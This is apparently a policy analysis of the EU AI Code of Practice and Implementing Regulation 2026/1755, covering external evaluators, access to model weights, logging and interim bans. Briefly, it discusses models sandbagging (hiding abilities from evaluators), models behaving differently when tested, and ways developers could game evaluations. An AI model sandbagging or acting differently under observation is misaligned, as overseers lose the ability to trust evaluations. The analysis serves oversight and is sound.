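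A company may use another developer's model as the reference only if it has the weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment, so downloading an open model will rarely be enough. If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The chapter does not automatically require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

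#### A failed search for evaluators

The other exception covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, and the chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. The company must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies.

A company that wants to avoid external evaluation could advertise poor terms and then report that nobody suitable applied. The chapter makes this harder by requiring the company to justify the lack of an external evaluation in its Model Report and to keep track of its key decisions so that the AI Office can ask for evidence. The company must also count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the break-in example, that could justify widening the margin from five points to ten, which would put the model in the higher tier.

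To count as qualified, evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They must also have proper information security and, if they need confidential information, agree to protect it. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The chapter does not specify whether a fee creates financial dependence, though an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would find it hard to meet this requirement. The AI Office sought experts' views on these criteria in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

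### What evaluators receive

External evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the company's own testing teams, under Appendix 3.4. Where a test calls for it, they should get:

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers
- activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes a text, and logits, the raw scores from which it picks each next word
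- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins), relevant training data and past test results
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help to run long tests, repeat them and fix software errors

Most of this applies only "as appropriate", and the company initially decides what is appropriate. It can also consider the risk of a leak when it gives deeper access. It must run background checks on contractors who might obtain the weights of an unreleased model.

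The chapter gives 20 business days or more as an example of testing time that should suit most risks and most kinds of test, but it sets no minimum. A company could defend a shorter period for a simple, familiar test, or for one that evaluators had prepared in advance. But the time must cover designing the test, debugging it and analysing the results, so a company would struggle to justify three days for a new method.

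The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. Otherwise it could train the model to handle the specific test questions, and the next evaluation would give a falsely reassuring score.

#### Access after release

External testing continues once the model is on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its chain of thought and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They can provide access through an API, on their premises or on their hardware. They do not have to provide it for a particular risk if the model is similarly safe or safer for that risk.

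The rules on publication are clearer after release than before it. A company must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow its disclosure procedure, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, or six weeks. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for tests before release. The Model Report must include any available reports from those tests, as far as confidentiality agreements permit, but an evaluator who wants to publish what it found before launch has to negotiate that right in its contract.

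### A release calendar for an invented model

Suppose the company that decides on 1 March to train a large model, and notifies the Commission on 15 March, does so in 2027. The model is ready for full testing at the start of October, and the company wants to launch on Monday 15 November. The calendar below ignores public holidays.

| Date | Step | Source of the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | The company notifies the Commission. | AI Act: two weeks |
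| 12 April | The company confirms its framework. | Code: four weeks after notification |
| 19 April | The AI Office has access to the framework. | Code: five business days |
| 9 August to 3 September | The company runs a public call for evaluators. | Code's example: 20 business days |
| 6 September to 1 October | The company signs contracts and sets up secure access. | The company's own estimate |
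| 4 to 29 October | Internal and external teams test the model. | Code's example: 20 business days |
| 1 to 12 November | The company fixes problems, decides on the risks and writes the report. | The company's own estimate |
| 15 November | The company launches the model and sends the Model Report. | Code: by the time of release |
| 6 December | Last day for the full report, if the company sent an interim one. | Code: 15 business days after release |
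| 15 May 2028 | The company updates the report, if this is still one of its most capable models and has changed. | Code: at least every six months |

The search for external evaluators takes place while the model is still in training, so it doesn't delay release. The external and internal tests run at the same time, and the chapter suggests 20 business days for each. On this schedule, external evaluation adds almost no time to what a careful company would spend anyway.

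If the company instead first thinks about evaluators on 4 October, it launches eight weeks late. With the same intervals, the call ends on 29 October, the contracts are ready on 26 November and the tests finish on 24 December. The company then takes two weeks to decide and launches on 10 January. It could not easily rely on the exception for failed searches, because it did not start its search early.

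If a competitor launches in late October, the company can bring its own launch forward a little, but it must still complete the assessment first. If the tests turn up nothing that needs fixing, it could complete its risk decision over the weekend, launch on 1 November with an interim report and send the full report by 22 November.

The timetable is more of a burden for a company that improves its model often. When a deliberate change materially alters what a model can do, the company must complete the full assessment and update the report before it offers the new version. A company that releases a clearly stronger version every two months has about 43 business days per version, 20 of which would be spent on testing. Reusing results that are still valid should shorten the work, but old results are least reliable when the new model is stronger.

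### Delay and trade secrets

Google signed with reservations, warning in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that "steps that slow approvals, or requirements that expose trade secrets" could hold back the development and release of models in Europe. The concern about approvals fits the Code badly, because the AI Office does not approve models before release. Testing does take time, but the company controls most of that time if it plans ahead.

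The worry about secrets is better founded. Google's German subsidiary had already raised it during the drafting, in a position paper called *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which argued that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. The German parliament's lobbying register lists Google Germany as the source of the entry (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025).

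The final chapter addresses the bottleneck through the exception for failed searches. It also reduces the risk that evaluators will leak confidential information, because they must agree to protect it before they see any. Companies have much less protection when they share information with the AI Office. They may redact the Model Report only where a national security law requires it. The report must describe, at a high level, the techniques and assets that the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, which would be very valuable information to a competitor. Article 78 requires officials to keep this information confidential, but that does not protect it if someone breaks into the AI Office's systems.

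The exception for national security could also leave the AI Office without the test results that matter most. If American law classifies the results of a weapons-related test, an American company may have to withhold them from its report.

Some in the industry thought the drafters had listened. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include large software companies, welcomed the final version's "better protections of trade secrets" and closer fit with the Act, but still had concerns about some provisions (BSA, 2025).

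### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Two months earlier, ten trade associations had made a similar complaint about the third draft. Their joint statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), gave the mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments as an example.

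The critics are right that neither Article 55 nor Recital 114 of the Act requires external evaluators in every case, whereas Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires them by default. The European Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" and doesn't extend existing ones. That is legally true, because a company can decline to sign, as Meta did, but it is less convincing in practice if the Commission uses the Code to judge companies that haven't signed it.

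The unsigned filing in the German lobby register proposed a compromise that would have made external assessment optional, and encouraged it only if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the provider lacked enough expertise of its own and qualified assessors were available. The final text has close equivalents of two of these conditions, since a company can skip the external test if its model is similar to a safe one or if it can't find evaluators. In-house expertise doesn't exempt it. That seems right, because even a company with excellent testers has a commercial interest in the result, and an outside test is meant to correct for that as well as for gaps in knowledge.

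The filing's other argument was that the science of evaluation is new and there are few good assessors. The shortage is a fair reason for an exception but a poor reason to make the whole requirement optional, because evaluators are unlikely to invest in staff and secure facilities without steady demand.

CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement by an association of technology companies, called the final safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", again with external evaluations as the example. The chapter lets companies write their own risk criteria and leaves the safety margin open, so "prescriptive" is a strange word for it. The word better fits some of the details, such as the suggestion that evaluators have a PhD or three years' experience, though the chapter offers these only as indications. *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), from the German digital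 association Bitkom, was milder. It mentioned a chance of more legal certainty and warned of difficult risk testing and a heavy bureaucratic burden.

### The companies that signed

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Because a company can sign the chapters separately, xAI took on the same duties before release as Google or OpenAI, but it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

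OpenAI announced that it would sign the Code if the Board approved the text. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented the Code as reinforcing what the company already did, such as publishing reports on its models' risks and bringing in outside experts to attack the models. It also asked for simple rules for start-ups. The chapter partly provides these, since smaller companies may shorten their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with finding evaluators. A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) said that the company's Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with the Code.

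Anthropic also said that it intended to sign, but it asked for flexibility because the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the Code covers. It pointed out that it had revised its own safety policy several times in under two years. The chapter allows almost all the flexibility Anthropic requested. Companies choose their own test methods, update their frameworks as they learn and may use alternative methods if they can show equal or better safety. As a result, two signatories can test the same kind of model in different ways and reach different decisions while both meet their commitments.

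### Who has signed, and what everyone else must show

According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. The Commission lists xAI separately, as a signatory to the safety chapter only.

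The duties before release probably make little difference to many of the companies that have signed the code, because the safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are in the systemic-risk class. Meta has still not signed, and neither have the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its legal obligations. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. A provider without external evaluators would then have to explain why its internal tests were enough. It could cite Recital 114, and it might well succeed if its tests were thorough and its records complete.

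Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code. This difference in treatment is the Commission's answer to CCIA Europe's complaint that signing put companies at a disadvantage. The answer holds only if the AI Office sends more requests to companies outside the Code. If it doesn't, a company with a strong internal team could avoid the external tests by doing little more than extra paperwork.

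The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith, and would work with them so that they could release models without delay. That promise ended on 2 August 2026, when enforcement began.

Signatories can leave the Code at any time. A company that objects to the external tests could withdraw shortly before a launch, but it would then have little time to show by other means that it complies with Article 55, and the AI Office would know that it had just withdrawn.

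## Regulation 2026/1755: access to models and the industry's objections

A company that leaves the Code shortly before a launch is still subject to Article 92 of the Act, which lets the Commission demand access to its model. The Act doesn't settle how extensive that access can be or how the company can defend itself if the evaluation results are bad. The Commission addressed both questions in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. An implementing regulation sets out how to apply an existing law and has to stay within it, and much of the industry's criticism is that this one goes beyond the Act.

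The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) has the longest list of objections. BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, made many of the same points. Uuk wrote *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He supported deep access and wanted several of the rules to be stricter. The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July.

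### The access the Commission can order

To get access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision that sets the conditions and deadline and specifies the technical means, tools and components the provider must make available. The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation. It can include an API, source code, weights and the servers that host the model. Testers can also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. For example, they could stop the model halfway through a task, suppress the internal activity that seems to represent being tested, and see whether the model behaves differently.

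Under the final text, the European Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

Uuk had asked for an explicit right to test versions of the model with and without its safeguards. The final text does not mention these versions, but the Commission can probably demand them, since the provider must give access to all the elements of the model needed for the evaluation. Experts with access to the weights can also remove the model's refusals on their own.

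### An invented request, from decision to report

Suppose the company in the release calendar launched its model on 15 November 2027 and plans to release a much stronger version on 20 March 2028. Both versions come from the same training run, so the Commission considers them one model that is already on the market. In the company's own tests, the new version broke into practice hospital networks in 8% of attempts. On 10 January the scientific panel alerts the AI Office that it considers this figure far too low.

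The Commission consults the Board and adopts its decision on 24 January. By 7 February, the company must provide:

- an API for the planned version, with its filters switched on
- the version with the fewest safeguards, including its chain of thought
- access to the weights on the company's own servers, so that the experts can retrain the model
- the source code of the filters
- enough capacity to process 20 million tokens an hour.

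The last item may look like a technicality, but a provider could otherwise comply on paper and still make the tests impossible. If the experts want to run 400 tasks 25 times each, and each run takes 100,000 tokens, they need:

400 × 25 × 100,000 = 1 billion tokens

With a limit of one million tokens an hour, the tests would take about 42 days of continuous running and finish after the launch. At 20 million an hour, they would take 50 hours. The regulation lets the Commission set minimum requirements for throughput, performance and delay.

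The Commission then appoints two experts from its standing list. One of them advised a rival provider ten months earlier. The Commission must consider that contract but can still appoint her. She files a declaration of interest, and the company objects in writing. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not suspend the tests in the meantime. Here the Commission keeps her on because the contract has ended.

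The experts work from 7 February to 3 March. With the filters on, the model gets in on 9% of attempts, much as the company reported. After the experts retrain it to stop refusing, it gets in on 46%. They deliver their report on Friday 17 March, three days before the launch.

The regulation contains almost nothing about this report. It doesn't set a format or a deadline, doesn't give the company a right to comment on a draft, and doesn't require the Commission to publish a summary. Uuk had asked for published summaries with the trade secrets removed, and for testing periods that match the model's complexity. The Commission adopted neither proposal, so it decides case by case how long the experts have for testing.

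The launch can go ahead on 20 March unless the Commission acts over the weekend. The Commission can ask the company under Article 93 of the Act to strengthen the filters before the launch, or it can try to use the disputed power to order interim measures.

If the company had refused access, it would have risked a fine. The regulation's rules on time limits also mention periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of delay. But Uuk noticed that neither the Act nor the draft regulation explained when the Commission may impose these payments on a model provider or how high they may be, and the final text does not fix this. A company that values a few weeks' delay more than the fine therefore has less reason to grant access than it would if the penalty grew daily.

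### What changed between March and July

| Issue | Draft, March 2026 | Objection or request | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Included in the list | CCIA Europe: far beyond similar EU laws. BSA: delete it. | Kept, and the list is expressly open-ended. Access must suit the aims of the evaluation. |
| Logs | The Commission may have them disabled and removed, to the extent necessary | CCIA Europe and BSA: delete the power. Uuk: keep it. | The Commission may have them disabled, to the extent necessary. |
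| Security | Experts promise confidentiality; the Commission considers their security | CCIA Europe: strict, verified standards and deletion of data | The Act's data security and deletion duties also cover experts. No detailed standard. |
| Objections to experts | No procedure | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Providers may submit reasoned observations. |
| Experts who test rivals' models | Allowed | CCIA Europe: risk of leaks between competitors | Allowed, but the Commission must consider earlier appointments. |
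| Experts' ties to providers | Contracts in the previous 12 months | Uuk: cover more kinds of tie, publish declarations, restrict later jobs | Contracts in at least the previous 12 months, plus a declaration of interest |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Real-time data sharing | The Commission decides the method | CCIA Europe: consult the provider | The Commission decides, and may first invite proposals. |
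| Interim measures | Allowed before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete. Uuk: extend to later stages. | Unchanged |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | CCIA Europe: only for significant new evidence | By a decision; the words "at any time" are gone. |

The industry got more time and a say about the experts, but it got little on access itself, and one change there went against it. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft's list of access types seemed not to be exhaustive. The Commission added the words "not limited to", confirming that it is not.

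### Employee-level access and the weights

CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the normal method and deeper access to be a last resort. Its description of the draft's access as unlimited was an exaggeration even in March, because the Commission can evaluate a model only on the grounds in Article 92, and Article 78 limits the data it may request to what is strictly necessary. The new requirement that access be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation gives a provider one more argument in court. However, it is looser than the necessity test that BSA wanted, since a form of access can be appropriate without being necessary.

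AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had another objection to employee-level access, which it called an inconsistent standard that depends on the provider (PPC Land, 2026). At one company, hundreds of engineers may be able to copy the weights, while at another only a handful can view them under supervision. If employees' access were the maximum, the stricter company would have to give the Commission less access. The final text mentions employee-level access only as an example of what the Commission may ask for, which mostly removes this problem but gives the Commission a wider power.

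The same association objected that a provider could not contest the terms of access before complying with them. The regulation still has no procedure for doing so. A provider can ask for a longer deadline if it gives reasons before the original one expires, and it can challenge the Commission's decision before the Court of Justice. But a challenge does not by itself suspend the decision, so the provider would have to persuade the judges to suspend it.

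BSA asked the Commission to remove source code, third-party access to weights and the power to modify the system's state from the regulation. Removing source code would have changed nothing, because Article 92 of the Act also names it. The worry about modification was that officials might alter a model while millions of people were using it. The final wording makes this less likely, because it covers changes "during interaction with the model", which most naturally means the testers' own session.

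BSA pointed out that governments increasingly expect developers to guard model weights closely, and argued that a European demand for them could encourage countries with weaker security or hostile aims to demand them too. It also argued that the Code of Practice doesn't require companies to hand weights to evaluators. That comparison is limited, since the Code covers testers whom the company lets in, whereas the Commission may be investigating because it doubts their tests.

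Uuk argued that evaluators cannot detect some risks through an API. He cited METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, which warned that its set-up for evaluating OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", in which a model deliberately hides an ability. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers may not notice this.

However, testers can have access to weights without holding a copy. BSA itself proposed, among other alternatives, a secure environment in which testers run their experiments while the developer keeps custody of the model. Depending on what the environment allows, they could retrain the model and examine its activations. The regulation lets the Commission set such conditions, and in most cases the Commission should, because it gets the results it needs without creating a second copy to protect. It would need a good reason to insist on a transfer, such as evidence that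 the provider had tampered with the environment.

BSA also noted that many providers offer their models through other companies' cloud services and may have no right to give officials access to the servers. The developer of an open model may not host it. The final text contains no exception for either case. The Commission can hardly fine a provider for failing to open a building that belongs to someone else, but it would have been better to say so in the text and add a separate procedure for the hosting company, as BSA suggested.

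### Should the company be able to watch the tests?

If the experts work on the company's servers, the company can normally record everything they do. The regulation therefore allows the Commission to have logging switched off, and both industry associations objected to this.

CCIA Europe argued that logs record who had access and help detect intruders, and that the Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity. Switching the logs off could also put a company in breach of rules that other regulators enforce, such as data protection or financial rules. BSA added that without logs a provider cannot verify that the Commission's experts used the source code or weights only for the stated purpose.

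Neither association mentioned that the draft already limited this power. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* confirms that the Commission could use it only as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The final text keeps that limit and no longer lets the Commission have logging measures removed, so a company can leave its logging software in place and switch it back on afterwards.

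The reasoning behind the power also appears in the Code, which bars signatories from storing or analysing external evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, so that they can't prepare the model for the test questions. Uuk considered the Commission's power proportionate for the same reason. A company that watched the tests could also work out what the Commission suspects. OpenAI signed the Code, which makes its trade association's opposition to the entire power a little awkward.

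The two concerns are mostly about different records. To catch a thief who has stolen an expert's password, the company mainly needs to know who connected, when, from where and how much data left the building. Take the model with 400 billion parameters from the first section, and assume that each parameter takes up two bytes:

400 billion × 2 bytes = 800 gigabytes

The billion tokens of text in the hospital tests take up only about 4 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. An alarm that goes off when someone copies 100 gigabytes would detect the theft without being set off by the tests, and nobody at the company would have to read the questions.

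An order that switches off the recording of questions and answers but leaves the alarm for bulk copying running would therefore meet most of both sides' concerns. It would also fit the necessity test better, because the Commission would struggle to explain why a confidential evaluation requires disabling that alarm. Recording and security monitoring can't be separated completely, because the times and sizes of requests can reveal something about the tests, and some security systems look for misuse by reading what users type. For those cases, BSA proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides, and CCIA Europe proposed a controlled testing environment. The Commission could also have an outside body keep the full records under seal, so that investigators could open them after a suspected theft.

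The conflict with the Act's own cybersecurity duty is less serious than it sounds, because the Commission enforces that duty and could hardly fine a company for following the Commission's own order. Other regulators might still penalise the company, so a company with a legal duty to keep certain logs should tell the Commission before the tests begin.

Even with logs switched off, a company that knows which account belongs to the experts could route them to a safer model than the one its customers get. To rule this out, the experts need some access to the weights or servers so that they can compare the version they tested with the version on sale.

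### Security at the Commission and among its experts

Developers have most reason to fear leaks when their secrets leave their own systems. The Code specifies the kind of attacker that signatories must protect their weights against, but the regulation sets no comparable requirement for the Commission. If the Commission stored a copy of the weights less securely than the company does, thieves would target that copy.

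CCIA Europe asked for a strong security provision modelled on the EU's data protection law, binding checks on experts' security, and deletion of data at the end of an expert's contract. It got part of this. The final text applies Article 78(2) of the Act to the experts, so they too must have adequate and effective cybersecurity and delete data once they no longer need it. The EU treaty rule on professional secrecy also binds them, even after their duties end. But before appointing an expert, the Commission only has to "take into account and assess" whether the expert has security protocols or access to them. It doesn't have to reject a candidate whose protocols are poor, though it may dismiss an expert who later fails to protect secrets.

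This part of the confidentiality objection is therefore still valid. The Commission could answer it by publishing the security standard it applies to itself and its experts, and by leaving weights with the provider whenever it can.

#### Choosing the experts

The AI Office needs outside help, as its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission normally finds experts through an open call and can keep a standing list for quick appointments. It can also use a procurement procedure or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), whose members work for insurers and pension funds that use general-purpose models, strongly supported the draft's provisions on experts.

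CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments from the panel because its members also alert the AI Office to dangerous models. In the invented case, a panel member who had called the company's 8% figure far too low would have an interest in being proved right. The Commission kept direct appointments, which are useful when a launch is weeks away. It could avoid most of the conflict of interest by choosing members who had no part in the alert.

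The association also wanted a way to object to an expert, since a company may know about a past lawsuit or a link to a competitor that the Commission has missed. Providers can now submit observations, but only about experts the Commission has already appointed. The Commission "may" dismiss an expert, but doesn't have to, if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. A company with a strong suspicion but no documents will probably fail. The rule on dismissal also contains a drafting error. It refers to observations under paragraph 4 of the article, but the right to submit them is in paragraph 5.

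CCIA Europe warned that experts who evaluate several competing providers might let one company's secrets slip to another. The Commission must now consider earlier appointments when it assesses an expert's independence, but it can still appoint the same person again. Under a ban on reappointment, if ten providers each needed one team for cyber offence and one for biological risks, the Commission would have to find twenty teams, when two could otherwise do the work in turn. Experts who have tested several models can also judge better whether a result is unusual. Strict confidentiality and a gap between assignments seem a better remedy than a ban.

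Uuk worried more about experts' ties to the companies they test. He noted that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the industry within the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering five years. The draft covered only the past year and focused on formal contracts, which left out research grants, free computing time and seats on advisory boards.

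Even so, Uuk did not ask for the strictest rules at once, because too few people can do this work. Under his proposal, experts could come straight from a provider until 2 August 2028, as long as they cut their current ties. After that, a conflict of interest involving any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. The Commission chose a permanent rule between these two, which covers at least the previous 12 months but does not automatically exclude anyone. It also added a declaration of interest and a power to dismiss experts, both of which Uuk had requested.

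It did not adopt his proposal to restrict which jobs experts can take for 12 months after an appointment, so an expert can test a company's model in February and join that company in April. The regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers of a company under investigation, who for three years must report if they go to work for that company or its competitors. This gap is hard to defend, because an expert hoping for a job has at least as much reason to go easy on a company as a lawyer has to pass on secrets.

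### The right to reply and access to the file

Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. If the invented company receives them on Monday 3 April 2028, the reply period starts on the next working day, and the company has until at least 24 April to respond. Under the March draft, it might have had only two weeks.

CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, in line with EU competition cases, and up to two months for complex cases. The final regulation sets a minimum of 21 days, and the provider can request an extension if it gives reasons before the period ends. Three weeks is still short for repeating an experiment that took the experts four weeks. The Commission should grant extensions readily when the dispute is about test results, especially if the model is already off the market and the delay puts nobody at risk.

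The association also complained about the 50-page limit on the reply. At up to 4,700 characters a page, the reply can have 235,000 characters, or close to 40,000 words, not counting annexes with evidence. Few defences need more than that. BSA made a more useful suggestion, a right to an oral hearing before an independent officer, as in competition cases, but the Commission did not add one. A hearing could help when two teams disagree about why a model failed a task, because an hour of questions may settle more than another exchange of letters.

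#### Who sees the secrets

Once the company has received the findings, it can ask for the Commission's file. It gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not tell the company what the redacted parts contain.

Suppose the file on the invented company includes a rival's description of its hospital filter, which the Commission used for comparison. The company's outside expert can read the description and argue that the comparison is unfair, but the company's engineers, who know their own filter best, can't see it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers, if disclosing it would do more harm than it would help the defence.

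CCIA Europe called third-party access to the file overly broad and wanted it limited to those who need to know. The restriction to named outsiders is already fairly close to that, and according to PPC Land it was in the draft too. The association had a stronger point about the deadline for objections. If the Commission intends to disclose information that a company has marked as confidential, the company has one week to object. The regulation itself sets that deadline, and the rule on extensions covers only time limits that the Commission sets. A company that has to check hundreds of documents in that time may well miss something.

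If a company objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before it discloses anything, which gives the company a chance to go to court.

The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for access, starts the five years again, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court. A provider that gives a false answer on 1 March 2027 can therefore risk a fine until 1 March 2037. CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the five-year period instead of restarting it. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission kept the restart and in October proposed the same approach for the AI systems it supervises directly.

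### Can the Commission keep a model off the market?

Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including measures that prevent a model from being made available on the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if it has made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

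CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives the Commission no such power over models. It said that the Act and the EU's general market surveillance law allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to them.

The regulation's legal basis supports this argument. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, one on the arrangements for evaluations and one on the procedure for fines. An order to keep a model off the market is neither a way of testing it nor a step towards a fine, especially as the Commission can issue the order only before proceedings begin. The preamble explains the rules on access, hearings, files and time limits but doesn't mention interim measures.

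The Digital Omnibus also supports the association's argument. Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, as Rijo notes, twelve days before the Commission adopted the regulation. The text published by the Future of Life Institute gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems and expressly provides for decisions to prohibit or restrict such a system. The lawmakers could have given the Office the same powers over models, but they did not.

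The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 of the Act already allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On this view, lawmakers did not need to grant the power again in the Omnibus, and Article 5(3) only sets out how to use it in an emergency. Article 5(3) even adds conditions, since it requires urgency and a preliminary finding of a breach before a withdrawal, and Article 93 requires neither.

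Article 5(3) doesn't refer to Article 93, which makes this answer less convincing. The difference between a request and an order could also matter when a provider disobeys. The Act provides for fines when a provider ignores a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention orders under Article 5(3). The Commission can't create a new ground for fines in an implementing regulation.

**A court would probably not accept Article 5(3) as a separate power to ban models, but might well accept it as an urgent procedure for Article 93.** The Commission can reduce the risk by basing any order on both articles. If the company sells the model as its own chatbot, the AI Office can also act against the chatbot under the Omnibus, which gives it clear powers. That wouldn't stop the company from selling other businesses access to the model through an API.

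CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives the provider no right to be heard. This objection is weaker, because model providers already have the procedural rights of the market surveillance law, as the recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page confirms. In urgent cases, the hearing can follow the measure. More seriously, Article 5(3) sets no end date for an interim measure and doesn't require the Commission to open proceedings within a certain time, so a temporary ban could become permanent in practice.

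Uuk wanted the power to be wider, and asked the Commission to confirm that it covers models already on sale and to allow interim measures after proceedings have opened. The confirmation is probably unnecessary, since "making available" in the Act includes continued supply. But he is right that it makes little sense to restrict interim measures to the period before proceedings open. If the Commission discovers an urgent danger a month into a case, it has to use Article 93 instead of Article 5(3). It may therefore delay opening a case, which makes the provider wait longer for access to the file.

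The industry was also concerned that interim measures might be technically unworkable for open models. This is largely true once a model is published, but before then the company only has to refrain from uploading a file. An early order would be most useful for these models, since a later one would achieve so little.

But the Commission needs a preliminary finding of a breach, and there may be no breach to find before a first release, because only the duty to notify clearly applies that early. If the company has notified the model on time, tested it properly and still built something dangerous, Article 5(3) doesn't apply. The Commission would then have to evaluate the model and request measures under Article 93, and the company could refuse on the ground that the Act doesn't yet cover its model.

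## The AI Office's criteria for external evaluators

If a company can refuse the Commission access to its model until launch day, the only outsiders who have tested the model by then are likely to be evaluators the company hired. The Code of Practice normally requires signatories to hire qualified, independent evaluators, but it doesn't specify how much money an evaluator can take from one developer and still count as independent. In July 2026 the AI Office proposed a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

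### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

The company usually picks the evaluator, negotiates the contract and pays for the work. It then cites the results in its Model Report to justify the release. The launch is easier if the evaluator finds nothing alarming, and a serious problem can delay it by weeks.

A contract can forbid the company to withhold the fee after a bad result. It is much harder to protect an evaluator against losing future work. Suppose an evaluator charges €500,000 per test and expects ten more tests from the same developer. If a harsh report lowers its chance of keeping that work by 30 percentage points, the report costs it, on average:

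0.3 × 10 × €500,000 = €1.5 million

That is three times the fee for the test, and nobody has broken the contract.

Reputation discourages lenient reports, because a developer gains little from a report that nobody believes, and an evaluator known for leniency may lose its other customers. But this works only if people find out which evaluators are lenient. A missed danger may take months to appear, and even careful evaluators miss some, so outsiders often can't tell whether an evaluator was lenient or unlucky.

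At least one developer accepts that the arrangement is flawed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from inside the company, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. In a pooled scheme, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. This would help only if the fund also chose the evaluators. If each company picked its own, strict evaluators would still lose work.

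Evaluators have proposed their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, concerns evaluators who work inside companies, but its conditions on independence would suit any external evaluator. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings. The evaluator should also have full editorial control. These conditions would exclude a consultancy that earns far more from reselling a developer's models than from testing them, but would allow an evaluator to earn its entire income from testing one developer's models.

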